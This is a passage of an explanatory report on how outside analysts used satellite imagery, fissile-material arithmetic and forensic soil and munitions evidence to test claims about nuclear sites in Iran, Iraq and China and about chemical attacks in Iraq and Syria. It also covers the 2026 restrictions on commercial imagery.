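A few months before the Natanz broadcast, another American group, GlobalSecurity.org, published a satellite image of new construction at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre southeast of Baghdad. Iraq's foreign ministry displayed the picture at a press conference, denied that the buildings had a military purpose, and took Western journalists on a controlled tour of parts of the site. Tim Brown of GlobalSecurity.org claims in *Spy Photos That Made History* that this was the first time a non-governmental organisation had used commercial images to influence a country suspected of illegally developing weapons of mass destruction.

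The picture probably prompted the press tour, since the Iraqis held it up themselves, but the suspicion it supported turned out to be wrong. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of resumed nuclear activity in the buildings that satellite images had shown to be new or rebuilt since 1998. His finding covered all such buildings inspected in Iraq, including those at Tuwaitha. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

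Satellite images showed real construction at both Tuwaitha and Natanz. The shape of the buildings at Natanz matched a particular process, while the new buildings at Tuwaitha, a known nuclear centre, could have had many purposes. Iraq's response, a careful tour, was also poor evidence either way, because the government would have organised one whether or not it was hiding a weapons programme.

Outsiders have had some of their clearest successes in showing that a building was not what someone claimed. In 2009 a former IAEA official told the Associated Press that Syria was building a centrifuge plant identical to one that the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had supplied to Libya. The news agency and independent analysts each bought a satellite picture of the site. The analysts matched the building to online photographs of a textile factory that an East German firm had built long before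 Syria had any contact with Khan. A German reporter later interviewed the engineer who had run the project.

In Myanmar, by contrast, satellite pictures supported an accusation by villagers, who told a local news weekly that the government had taken their farms and demolished their homes to build an arms factory. The government denied it, arrested the journalists and seized copies of the paper. Lewis and his colleagues located the site and bought pictures of it, which showed a large factory that looked exactly like those of the country's military industries.

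Natanz became a standard for testing later claims. When Lewis's team examined the Tehran office in 2015, it looked for signs of similar construction. The site was flat, so the builders could not have tunnelled sideways into a mountain, as Iran had done near Qom, and would probably have needed to dig a large open hole. Images from 2004 to 2008, the supposed building period, showed no such hole.

The missing excavation is better evidence than the absence of ventilation shafts in an image of the finished site, because builders can camouflage a finished shaft but would find it much harder to hide a large excavation for months. The images raised serious doubts about the allegation, and other evidence from Lewis's team then strengthened those doubts. Lewis does not claim that the images alone disproved the allegation.

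Mistakes in independent analysis of satellite images can go uncorrected. In government agencies, a second person checks an analyst's reading before it circulates. Puccioni and Ashdown found no comparable system outside government in *Raising standards*, a 2019 article in Jane's Intelligence Review. They blamed a shortage of trained reviewers and, at times, rivalry between organisations. Few editors know enough about satellite images to question an analyst's interpretation, and secrecy agreements may prevent former government analysts who spot an error from correcting it publicly.

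### When the companies stop selling

The company that sold the Institute its pictures in 2002 has since become part of Vantor. The US government had little reason to object to the sale, because it was accusing Iran of what the pictures seemed to show. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026, pictures of those sites also became evidence about US military operations.

Journalists had useful satellite images after the strikes of June 2025. The BBC's *Satellite images reveal new signs of damage at Iranian nuclear sites* showed damage to tunnels and access routes at the underground Fordo enrichment plant, which Israel had attacked on 23 June, a day after American bombers. It also showed Iranians already filling in craters at Natanz. A leaked US intelligence document was casting doubt on the strikes' overall impact at the time, and the images could not settle that question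 because they showed only the surface.

Iran also made the pictures less useful by building roofs. Sarah Burkhard of the Institute told CBS News (2026) that new roofs, visible in images from January 2026, seemed to be part of an operation to recover equipment or rubble "without letting us know what they are getting out of there". Satellites could still photograph the site every day, but the roofs hid what the workers were removing.

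A week after the war of 2026 began, Vantor's *When Events Can Be Seen from Space* (2026) argued for open access to satellite images. It appeared on 7 March with a picture of Natanz taken that day. Vantor said its earlier images showed workers clearing debris and repairing the pilot enrichment plant, which the strikes of June 2025 had badly damaged. Columbia Journalism Review reported that within days Vantor stopped its occasional releases of Gulf images to the wider press.

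According to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), Vantor could limit who ordered new images or bought existing ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating, or which their adversaries were targeting. The Institute had found Natanz by searching an archive, so a similar restriction on existing images could have stopped its investigation at the start.

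In *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026), Shakil reports that the ban Planet announced in April 2026 covered images from 9 March onward, but that the company would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. This let Planet decide which investigations deserved an exception. Planet had said the request to withhold images went to every provider, but Vantor told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it. The Pentagon declined to comment, so outsiders could not establish which providers had received the request.

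Lewis took the security argument seriously. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which summarised an article in The Economist, he thought commercial pictures had become good and plentiful enough to help an army choose targets and assess damage. He said the usual delay of a day or two had suited brief exchanges of fire, but nobody had prepared for a long war. His colleague Sam Lair said the researchers' main problem was how often they could get pictures, not their sharpness.

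How much a delay matters depends on the subject. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in a Storybench article republished by GIJN that even a two-week delay made it harder to reach firm conclusions about a missile strike while events were still unfolding. Such a delay would hardly have affected the Institute's work in 2002, since its picture of Natanz was already almost three months old when CNN broadcast it. An indefinite ban is much more serious for nuclear analysts, who need regular pictures to see what changes at a site. According to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), a *New York Times* report in November listed the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work that the restrictions had harmed.

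According to SatNews, Planet kept collecting and storing images while it blocked customers from seeing them. When it began lifting the restrictions in the summer, analysts could start reconstructing what had happened at places such as Isfahan and Bushehr. They recovered much of the record, but months too late to inform public debate during the fighting.

Other suppliers reduced the harm. Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other companies had quickly offered pictures of the same places. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* counted damage at American bases using 128 pictures released by Iranian media, 109 of which its reporters checked against free European images. That method is much less useful for watching Natanz, because Iran was eager to publish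 pictures of damaged American bases but has no such reason to publish pictures of its own nuclear sites.

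## China's nuclear forces: a warhead claim that failed and silo fields that were confirmed

China has never disclosed how many nuclear weapons it has. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, only three of the nine nuclear-armed states have ever declared the size of their stockpiles, so outsiders have to infer the rest. In 2011 a Georgetown University project wrongly suggested that China might have up to 3,000 warheads, about ten times the usual estimate. In 2021 two small teams correctly reported that China was building more than 200 missile silos in its northwestern deserts. Both claims relied on satellite images and other open sources, and both made China look more dangerous than most people had thought.

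### Tunnels and a number from 1986

Phillip Karber, a former senior Pentagon official, led the Georgetown project. The Pentagon commissioned him in 2008 to look into the "Underground Great Wall", a network of tunnels for China's missiles, according to a newspaper column cited in China Digital Times' *How Many Nukes Does China Have?* (2011). Over three years his students translated hundreds of documents, searched satellite images and obtained restricted Chinese military texts. The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011) describes the result as the largest body of public knowledge about the tunnels.

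Nobody disputed that China had dug a lot of tunnels, but Karber asked why it would need 3,000 miles of them for the roughly 300 warheads that American intelligence estimated it had. James Acton replied in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2011) that a government afraid of a first strike might well dig that much to protect a small force. Tunnel length can be used to estimate the maximum number of missiles hidden inside, but not the actual number.

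The warhead figures had to come from somewhere else, and Karber's slides cited "Chinese statements on nuclear weapons". Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, went looking for their origin with Jeffrey Lewis. Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber’s Sources*, and Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), describe this chain:

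1. Karber's sources were Chinese bloggers with no inside knowledge, who were asking whether figures they had seen online were true.
2. The bloggers were discussing an essay attributed to Yang Zheng, a student in Singapore. Lewis found that its text came from a 1995 thread on Usenet, an early internet forum, where an anonymous poster had made up a list of Chinese plants producing weapons material.
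3. That poster was relying on another participant, a mathematics professor, who had loosely summarised a magazine article.
4. The article had appeared in September 1995 in *The Trend*, an anti-Communist magazine in Hong Kong, under the pseudonym "Counter Left". It was the source of a figure of 2,350 warheads.
5. Much of the article closely resembled one that Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer, had published in the British magazine *Navy International* in October 1986.

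Hahn had divided the Chinese arsenal into 44 percent bombs, 34 percent strategic missiles, 20 percent tactical missiles and 2 percent mines. In 1995, *The Trend* gave 40, 34, 25 and 1 percent. That same year, its sister magazine published a count of Chinese warheads that went only as far as 1985, with a total of 1,245. Hahn's last figure was 1,230. Kulacki allows for other explanations, but copying is by far the most likely.

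Karber had written in an email that the figure of 2,350 reportedly came from a Chinese military document leaked in 1995. He had seen neither the document nor the magazine. Kulacki spent a week in Hong Kong's Central Library and found the article. Lewis says the article cites no leaked document and that the professor made a mistake, while Kulacki writes that its authors did claim to have one. Neither found such a document. Hahn had assumed about 70 new warheads a year, which would give roughly 1,860 by 1995, so somebody had also added nearly 500 to reach 2,350.

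One of the bloggers on Karber's slide had quoted Hahn by name, so the American origin of the numbers was in the project's own references. Karber later published a new slide that labelled the 2,350 figure "PRC '95 data". Kulacki (2011) points out in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the blog post cited for the figure credits *The Trend* in its first sentence.

### The plutonium check

Lewis had a quicker way to test the claim. Chinese warhead designs since the 1970s use plutonium, and China had made its military plutonium in just two reactors. A leaked US Department of Energy estimate put the total at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes. Lewis assumed 4 to 8 kilograms per warhead and concluded that China had probably made enough for no more than 375 warheads. His extreme upper bound takes the most plutonium and the smallest warheads:

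2,800 kg ÷ 4 kg = 700 warheads

At 4 kilograms each, 3,000 warheads would need 12 tonnes, more than four times the highest figure in the leaked estimate. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher who once worked in the Chinese nuclear weapons establishment, also concluded from the available material that China had a few hundred weapons. In *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, he argues that the tunnels protected these weapons.

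Lewis's ceiling may have been somewhat low. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of military plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in 2023. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think this could support about 1,000 warheads. If all of them contain plutonium, that is only 2.9 kilograms each. Even at that rate, 3,000 warheads would need three times the plutonium China is thought to have.

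Karber told the *Washington Post* that he did not have "the slightest idea" how many weapons China had, but that nobody else in arms control did either. He was wrong about the others, because they could put an upper limit on the number. By Lewis's account, the *Post* knew of Kulacki's research before it ran its story and then declined to print letters from either man. The claim led to congressional hearings, and officials had to spend time rechecking and defending estimates that had been right, according to Defense One.

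### How analysts found the silos

The 2021 discoveries began with a training site. In September 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described new silos near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, where China's missile force trains. Satellites had photographed one silo before builders covered it, and the pictures showed a deep shaft six metres wide inside a broader, shallower hole. Builders worked on the first four silos under solid, garage-like shelters. *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, published by the federation, describes the cover used for later silos as a climate tent or possibly an inflated bubble.

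These inflatable domes keep out sandstorms and stop fresh concrete from freezing in winter, when temperatures can fall below minus 25 degrees Celsius. They also hide the work from satellites, but a white dome the size of a football pitch in an empty desert is easy to recognise once an analyst knows what it covers.

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center who was about to return there to study, searched Planet's images of northwestern China. Near the city of Yumen he found the same domes, spread over about 700 square miles. Lewis and Eveleth (2021) explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that a high-resolution commercial image covers only about 30 square miles, so they would have needed at least 24 to cover the site and would have had to know where to point the satellite. Planet's satellites photographed the whole area almost daily at a resolution of three metres, which makes a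 dome about 70 metres long more than 20 pixels across.

Each dome stood about three kilometres from its nearest neighbour. Sites without a dome yet had round pits. Trenches, presumably for cables, ran from groups of ten sites to partly buried buildings that may be launch control centres. These buildings were being constructed by the same dig-and-cover method as at Natanz. The analysts dated the work by comparing images over time. They first told reporters that it had begun after February 2021, then found in older images that they had missed construction going back to March 2020.

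On 30 June 2021 the *Washington Post* published the finding in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (Warrick, 2021), which counted 119 sites, one fewer than Lewis and Eveleth. Less than four weeks later, Kristensen and his colleague Matt Korda announced a second field near Hami. They saw 14 domes and 19 more sites in preparation, and estimated from the grid layout that there would eventually be about 110 silos, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. A research institute of the US Air Force, which is not an outside watchdog, found the third field, near Ordos, using European satellite images.

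The publication dates in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, the start dates and first counts from Kristensen and Korda (2021), and the 2026 figures from the Federation's latest estimate.

| Field | Work began | Made public | First count or forecast | Silos in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | 120 | 120 |
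| Hami | February 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 110 | 110 |
| Ordos | April or May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | about 40 | 90 |

It took outsiders 15 months to notice Yumen and about five to notice Hami. The searches needed few people but depended on satellite companies for images. Planet supplied the pictures of Yumen. In *Event*, an account of an earlier conference, Kristensen credits free Google Earth images and sharper ones donated by two American companies. Foundations, including MacArthur and Ploughshares, helped pay for the Federation's follow-up.

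### Windmills, and what was under the domes

The Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied the finding. *Global Times*, a state-owned tabloid, reported that some people in China thought the sites might be foundations for wind turbines, according to Arise News. Wind farms also have regular spacing, so this was worth checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* examined a site elsewhere in China with a similar pattern, and sharper images showed much smaller structures for windmills.

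Better evidence came when the builders removed the domes, which they had done at 29 or more Yumen sites by late 2021. Each site had what looked like a silo hatch on a raised mound, a few small buildings and an access road with turns wide enough for a missile truck. The uncovered silos at Jilantai looked the same, and satellites had photographed what appeared to be a crew loading a missile into one. The Federation still wrote "suspected" and "apparent" throughout, and warned readers about confirmation bias.

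US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, also said the sites were silos. It very probably knew about them before the public did. Its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, had told Congress in April 2021 of a "breathtaking expansion" of China's nuclear forces, and the Pentagon had reported since 2018 that China was considering silos for a new missile. But officials had shown the public almost no evidence. Richard said he usually has to pay someone to do what the analysts did. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reports that their pictures seemed to convince some people who had doubted the Pentagon's estimates.

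### How many silos hold missiles

The Pentagon said in its 2024 report on China's military that China had loaded at least some of the silos. In December 2025 it said more than 100 of the 320 were loaded, all with missiles from the DF-31 family. Lewis and Eveleth had expected the DF-41 instead.

Outsiders have not been able to confirm the loading. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that the Federation's regular monitoring had not found enough evidence, and suggested that the Pentagon might be relying on informants or intercepted communications. By July 2026 Kristensen and colleagues had checked images from several companies and still had not seen widespread loading. They had seen covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen in the spring of 2024, but these were too low to load a missile under. The covers were consistent with American intelligence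 reports that corruption had left China with silo lids that did not work properly. Satellite images are more likely to show a repair that takes weeks than a loading operation, which might start and finish between two clear images.

Lewis thought from the start that China would probably move a small number of missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would have to hit every silo. The United States considered such a "shell game" in the late 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. Kristensen and Korda doubted the idea once there was more than one field, since a single large field would be enough for a shell game. Loading 100 of 320 silos fits Lewis's theory, but it also fits a delayed plan to fill them all.

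A missile in a silo may also have no warhead. China is thought to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, and Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 are on missiles, with considerable uncertainty. Construction has continued. Asia Times relays a 2026 Reuters report of more than 80 concrete launch pads and three octagonal compounds near the Hami field.

### How the Federation counts warheads

Four people at the Federation write the *Nuclear Notebook*, a series of estimates published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* since 1987. They use satellite images, military parades and translated documents to work out what launchers China has, then judge which have a nuclear role and assign a number of warheads to each. They compare the result with China's supply of weapons material and with government statements, and talk privately to officials where they can.

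The assumption about warheads per missile matters a great deal. In July 2021 the Federation credited China's long-range land-based missiles with about 185 warheads, and Yumen and Hami together would add 230 silos. CounterVortex's *China*, a condensed version of the Federation's report, gives totals for one warhead per new missile and for three:

185 + 230 × 1 = 415

185 + 230 × 3 = 875

The same pictures therefore supported two forecasts, one more than twice the other.

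The Federation now estimates that China has about 620 warheads, compared with about 290 in 2019. The Pentagon's figure was in the "low 600s" through 2024. The two figures agree partly because the Federation used the Pentagon's. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that the forces they can observe account for more than 600 warheads only if up to 160 are assigned to the new silos, which nobody outside government has seen China load on a large scale. Without those warheads, the total could be as low as 460.

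SIPRI also gives 620, but Kristensen and Korda (2026) wrote that estimate too, in *World nuclear forces*. The matching numbers from the Pentagon, the Federation and SIPRI are therefore not three separate counts. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which reports build on each other's estimates. Reports built on Hahn's numbers in the same way. The difference is that the Federation tells readers which parts of its estimate it could not check.

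Researchers and journalists cite the Federation because governments rarely publish a number with its reasoning. Breaking Defense (2025), for example, set the Pentagon's figure for China beside the Federation's estimates of about 3,700 American and 4,300 Russian warheads. The Federation's record is another reason to cite it. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said Russia had about 4,600 warheads, close to Kristensen and Korda's estimate of about 4,400. But Kristensen and Korda had years of treaty data on Russian forces. They never had such data for China, and the Russian data ended when the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

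Official forecasts about China have often been too high. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon's estimate was in the low 200s. But the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the Federation and others have considerably understated China's progress in weapons technology.

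The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add about 95 a year to get there from 620 in January 2026, but the Federation's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025. Korda nevertheless calls the projection increasingly plausible, citing work by VERTIC and another research group, Open Nuclear Network, showing that China has been expanding the factories that make warhead components.

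### Whether publication fed an arms race

The analysts who found the silos worried about how others would use the discovery. Lewis told the *Post* that it could increase pressure to speed up American nuclear modernisation, and blamed the emerging arms race largely on American weapons spending and missile defences. The Federation feared that the build-up would encourage worst-case planning, and urged the Biden administration to talk to China and not to overreact. They published the finding even though it helped people they disagreed with, which is a good reason to believe them.

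*Beijing's Bomb Buildup* (Brookes, 2021), a conservative commentary, immediately presented the silos as the explanation for officials' vague warnings that China might double, triple or quadruple its force. The Pentagon, which was defending a very expensive modernisation programme, relied on the outsiders' pictures to support its case and did not have to release any of its own.

Hu Xijin, the editor of *Global Times*, responded that China "must fully step up" its nuclear deterrent, according to The Globe and Mail's *China is building hundreds more missile silos, U.S. warns*. When the Pentagon announced in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 silos, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by The Edge Singapore, accused Washington of looking for a "pretext" to upgrade its own forces.

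It is much harder to find a decision that the silo discoveries changed. The American modernisation programme was already under way in 2021, and the size of the US stockpile stayed fairly stable through 2025. Admiral Richard complained that New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, left too few to deter both Russia and China. That limit is now gone, but nothing suggests that the treaty ended because of pictures of Chinese silos. Officials also wanted the public to see evidence of the build-up, and an Air Force institute found the third field within weeks. The silos would probably have become public fairly soon even if Eveleth had never looked, though perhaps without independent analysts to suggest that some might stay empty.

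Publication did not restrain China either. The field near Ordos grew from about 40 silos to 90 after its discovery was published. In response to the first discovery, the State Department asked Beijing to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The two governments held arms control consultations in November 2023, but two years later the Pentagon saw "no appetite" in Beijing for anything more comprehensive.

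Drawing on little-used Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China's leaders set the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016, during Xi Jinping's military reforms. They feared that American missile defences and precise weapons could leave China unable to strike back. If so, the 2021 publicity about the silo fields came too late to have caused the build-up. Zhang expects the force's eventual size to depend heavily on which defences and weapons the United States now chooses to build. In the American debate over that choice, the silo pictures are evidence for building more.

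## Reconstructing chemical attacks in Iraqi Kurdistan and Syria

On 25 August 1988, Iraqi aircraft bombed Birjinni, a Kurdish village of about 30 houses in northern Iraq. Villagers smelled rotten garlic, struggled to breathe and developed blisters. At least four people died. Iraq denied attacking the Kurds with chemical weapons. Nearly four years later, two American groups, Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch, took soil from the bomb craters and sent it to a laboratory.

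Until then, the evidence that Iraq had used chemical weapons had come mainly from refugees. In October 1988, doctors from Physicians for Human Rights examined dozens of them in Turkey and concluded that Iraq had dropped mustard gas and at least one nerve agent. But the doctors, like the accusers in the yellow rain dispute, had no sample from the attack in which an independent laboratory could confirm a chemical agent. Investigators could safely look for one only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi forces withdrew from much of the Kurdish north.

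### What sarin leaves in the soil

Sarin evaporates and reacts with water, so a search for the intact nerve agent years later will usually fail. Its breakdown products last much longer. Water first replaces the fluorine atom in sarin, and then, far more slowly, removes the part called the isopropyl group:

sarin + water → iPMPA + hydrogen fluoride

iPMPA + water → MPA + isopropyl alcohol

MPA (methylphosphonic acid) can come from several nerve agents, so it proves only that one of them was present. iPMPA (isopropyl methylphosphonic acid) still carries the isopropyl group, which identifies the agent as sarin.

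On 10 June 1992 the team's archaeologist, James Briscoe, took three samples from each of four craters about 700 metres from the village and sealed them in bags with Chicago police labels. Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) lists every handover after that. The samples left Iraq in a team member's luggage, went by air to New York and by courier to Oklahoma, Boston and Leeds, and reached Britain's Porton Down laboratory on 5 October. A chemist opened them the following February. The groups say nobody unpacked the samples on the way, but a suitcase is not secure, and a sceptic would have had to trust the groups on this.

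Porton Down found mustard gas or its breakdown products in the six soil samples from the first two craters, and MPA and iPMPA in the other six samples, which included pieces of metal. This difference makes contamination from a dirty bag or instrument less likely, since that would probably have left the same chemicals in all twelve. The laboratory also found tetryl, an explosive common in chemical munitions. Samples from two victims' graves were negative, but the chemists had examined only about three grams of clothing.

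Porton Down found nothing in samples from other places Iraq had attacked. *Nature breaks up Iraqi toxic trail* reports that the microbiologist Dlawer Ala'Aldeen brought back soil from three sites, including Halabja, where an attack killed an estimated 5,000 people. *Long term hazards of chemical weapon agents*, an account of such testing, says the samples came from farmed land. Nobody takes these results as evidence that Halabja was not attacked, and a negative result means little unless the sample comes from a heavily contaminated spot, such as the middle of a crater.

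Physicians for Human Rights' *Chemical Weapons* credits the group's 1988 refugee survey with prompting US Senate hearings. The Senate had already passed a bill to sanction Iraq that September, before the doctors reached the refugees, but the bill never became law. The 1993 soil results came too late for that debate, but the evidence was still useful in court. Clyde Snow, the forensic anthropologist who had taken custody of the samples, testified in 2006 at Saddam Hussein's trial for the campaign against the Kurds. Physicians for Human Rights publicly cited the samples during the trial. Iraq executed Hussein for another crime before the verdict, and the court convicted his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid of genocide in 2007. The court also had survivors' testimony and captured Iraqi documents, so the soil was at most one part of the case.

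### Identifying the Ghouta rockets

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. UN inspectors were already in the city and reached the impact sites within days. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* (John, van der Schans and colleagues, 2017) describes tests on tissue from a woman who died in Syria that year. Laboratories in the Netherlands and Germany found the same compound that had shown sarin was present at Birjinni. The use of sarin was therefore well established, but the UN team had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets.

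Residents had filmed the remains of the rockets, and Eliot Higgins, an English blogger with no military background, collected the videos. He compared details that look similar from most camera angles, such as the order of the parts and the shape of the tail. The large rocket from eastern Ghouta had a drum-shaped warhead in front of a much thinner motor. The design appeared in no standard reference book, so Higgins searched older videos from Syria and found it at earlier attacks. He later found footage of government forces firing rockets of the same design.

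Human Rights Watch did similar work with help from an activist in Ghouta, who measured the warhead of what the group called a 330mm rocket. The dimensions gave a volume of 50 to 60 litres. A second type, from Moadamiya in western Ghouta, was a Soviet-made 140mm rocket that could carry about 2.2 litres of sarin. Human Rights Watch's *Syria Government Likely Culprit Chemical Attack* (2013) argued that the government was probably responsible, partly because nobody had documented opposition forces with either rocket or its launcher. That is reasonable evidence, though rebels often captured government weapons.

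In the London Review of Books' *Whose sarin?*, the American reporter Seymour Hersh objected that US intelligence knew of another party in the war with access to sarin. But the attack needed a lot of it. The weapons analysts Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol counted at least 12 of the large rockets, each able to carry more than 50 litres, or over 600 litres in total if all were full. A rebel group able to make sarin in a small workshop would still have been far from producing that much.

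### Two flight paths and a rocket that could not fly far enough

To find a launch site, an analyst needs a direction and a range. The 140mm rocket can fly between 3.8 and 9.8 kilometres. Without a direction, that leaves a ring around the impact point with an area of

π × (9.8² − 3.8²) ≈ 256 square kilometres

The UN inspectors supplied the rockets' directions. At Moadamiya, a line from the crater back through a gap the rocket had torn in some plants pointed 35 degrees east of north. At Ein Tarma in eastern Ghouta, the motor of a large rocket was still stuck in soft ground and pointed 15 degrees north of west.

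Human Rights Watch's *Mapping Sarin Flight Path* (2013) extended both lines across the map. They met at a base of the Republican Guard's 104th Brigade, 9.5 kilometres from the first site and 9.6 from the second. The geometry is consistent. Seen from the base, the two impact sites lie 110 degrees apart, so the distance between them should be

√(9.5² + 9.6² − 2 × 9.5 × 9.6 × cos 110°) ≈ 15.6 kilometres

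and the group gives 16. But any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, and there were many bases around Damascus. The crossing marks a launch site only if both rockets came from the same place and could fly that far. The smaller one could, though only just. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it did not know the range of the larger one.

Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Postol, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that the rocket could fly only about 2 kilometres because its big, blunt warhead created so much drag. Their summary, *Possible Implications of Faulty US Technical Intelligence*, says the UN's assessment agreed. On the Ein Tarma line, the launcher would then have been 7.6 kilometres short of the base. This undermined the reconstruction, because the crossing depended on both rockets and one could not have come from the base.

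Lloyd and Postol were mainly challenging the US government. On 30 August 2013 the White House had published a map of government-controlled territory, and they argued that a rocket fired from anywhere in that territory could not have reached eastern Ghouta. According to the German broadcaster DW, they put the "heart" of Damascus 5 to 10 kilometres from the scene. Their argument showed that the American account was wrong about the range, the launch area or the map, but not that rebels had fired the rockets.

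A short range makes the bearing more useful. An error of 5 degrees moves the estimated launch point by about 840 metres at a range of 9.6 kilometres, but by only 175 metres at 2 kilometres. The rockets may still have come from more than one launcher. *How Intelligent is U.S. Intelligence?* (Lloyd and Postol, 2014) describes an impact area about 2,000 metres from east to west. A launcher due west of this area, with a maximum range of exactly 2 kilometres, could not have hit the eastern end. Either the launchers stood further north, or there were several positions, or some rockets flew slightly further than 2 kilometres.

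Higgins then looked for government troops closer to the impacts. A Russian film crew had travelled with Syrian army units that summer, and he matched buildings in its footage to satellite images. He concluded that the army held ground between the districts of Jobar and Qaboun, roughly 2 kilometres from the nearest impacts, and that the White House map had not shown this correctly. But in 2021 analysts working with the website Rootclaim read the directions of fire from photographs and videos of seven impacts and traced them to a field that they placed in opposition territory.

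The launch site remains in dispute. Rootclaim's and Higgins's results both depend on exactly where the front line ran that night, and Rootclaim's also depends on bearings taken from pictures. The evidence about the weapon is stronger. Government forces used this kind of rocket, and in 2018 Reuters reported that laboratories had matched chemical markers in the Ghouta sarin to samples from the stockpile Syria had surrendered. The government very probably carried out the attack, but probably not in the way the best-known map suggested.

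Postol was right about the range but unreliable on later attacks. After sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, he argued that rebels had set off a charge on the ground. He said a dead goat about 40 metres from the crater lay upwind and so must have been placed there. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a critique noting that videos could not show how the metal in the crater had become bent. UN and chemical weapons investigators later blamed the Syrian government.

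### How to count several hundred attacks

Most chemical attacks in Syria got far less attention than Ghouta. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin research group, set out to count them all. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) reported at least 336 attacks. GPPi attributed about 98 percent to the government and the rest to Islamic State. By May 2020 it had counted 349 of 519 reported attacks, leaving out about a third.

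In *Methodology*, Lütkefend and Schneider (2020) explain the rules. Where the details allow, they treat munitions that land within 1,000 metres and 120 minutes of each other as one attack. They class UN and international inspection teams as authoritative sources, and rescuers, doctors and documentation groups close to the events as primary ones. Human rights groups, media and governments count as secondary. A report enters the total if it reaches any of these levels:

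| Level | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Credibly substantiated | One primary source, or two secondary sources or videos and images |
| Established | Two primary sources, or one primary and two secondary |
| Comprehensively confirmed | One authoritative source, or three primary, or two primary and two secondary |

A single report from a rescue group is enough to meet the lowest level. The best-known of these groups, the White Helmets, worked in opposition areas with money from Western governments. Dust and smoke can also cause some of the same symptoms as chlorine, such as difficulty breathing. The researchers acknowledge that some reports may be false. They also think they missed many attacks, especially government attacks on areas held by Islamic State, where residents could rarely use phones.

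GPPi attributed attacks by type of munition, such as chlorine cylinders dropped from helicopters or M4000 bombs filled with sarin, instead of investigating who was behind each one. For each type, it looked for a "hinge case", an attack that investigators had already attributed or that had unusually complete evidence, and attributed the other attacks of that type to the same side. This works well when only one side has the aircraft. But the 98 percent figure depends on a handful of judgments, and a mistake in one of them would affect the attribution of many attacks.

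Official bodies have attributed far fewer attacks. The main body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. From 2015 to 2017 it ran a joint investigation with the UN. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* covered nine cases, and by the end of the investigation the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. A new OPCW team took over in 2019. Its first report, OPCW (2020), found "reasonable grounds" to blame the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. The team also blamed the government for two more attacks, at Saraqib and Douma, and Islamic State for one.

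Up to 2024, that made nine government attacks out of twelve, or 75 percent. This lower share does not contradict GPPi's, because the investigators chose cases for the available evidence, not as a representative sample. The UN's human rights commission on Syria, working separately, attributed more than thirty attacks to the government. These findings support GPPi's account of the main pattern but cannot confirm its total. GPPi also used official findings as hinge cases, so some agreement between its results and the official ones is to be expected.

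### The dispute over Douma

Residents of Douma, a suburb in eastern Ghouta, filmed dozens of bodies in an apartment building on 7 April 2018, near the end of the siege there. A yellow gas cylinder lay over a hole in the building's roof terrace, and another lay on a bed in a second building. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors reached the scene. The *New York Times* and the London group Forensic Architecture built a 3-D model from the videos and concluded that a helicopter had dropped the cylinder on the terrace.

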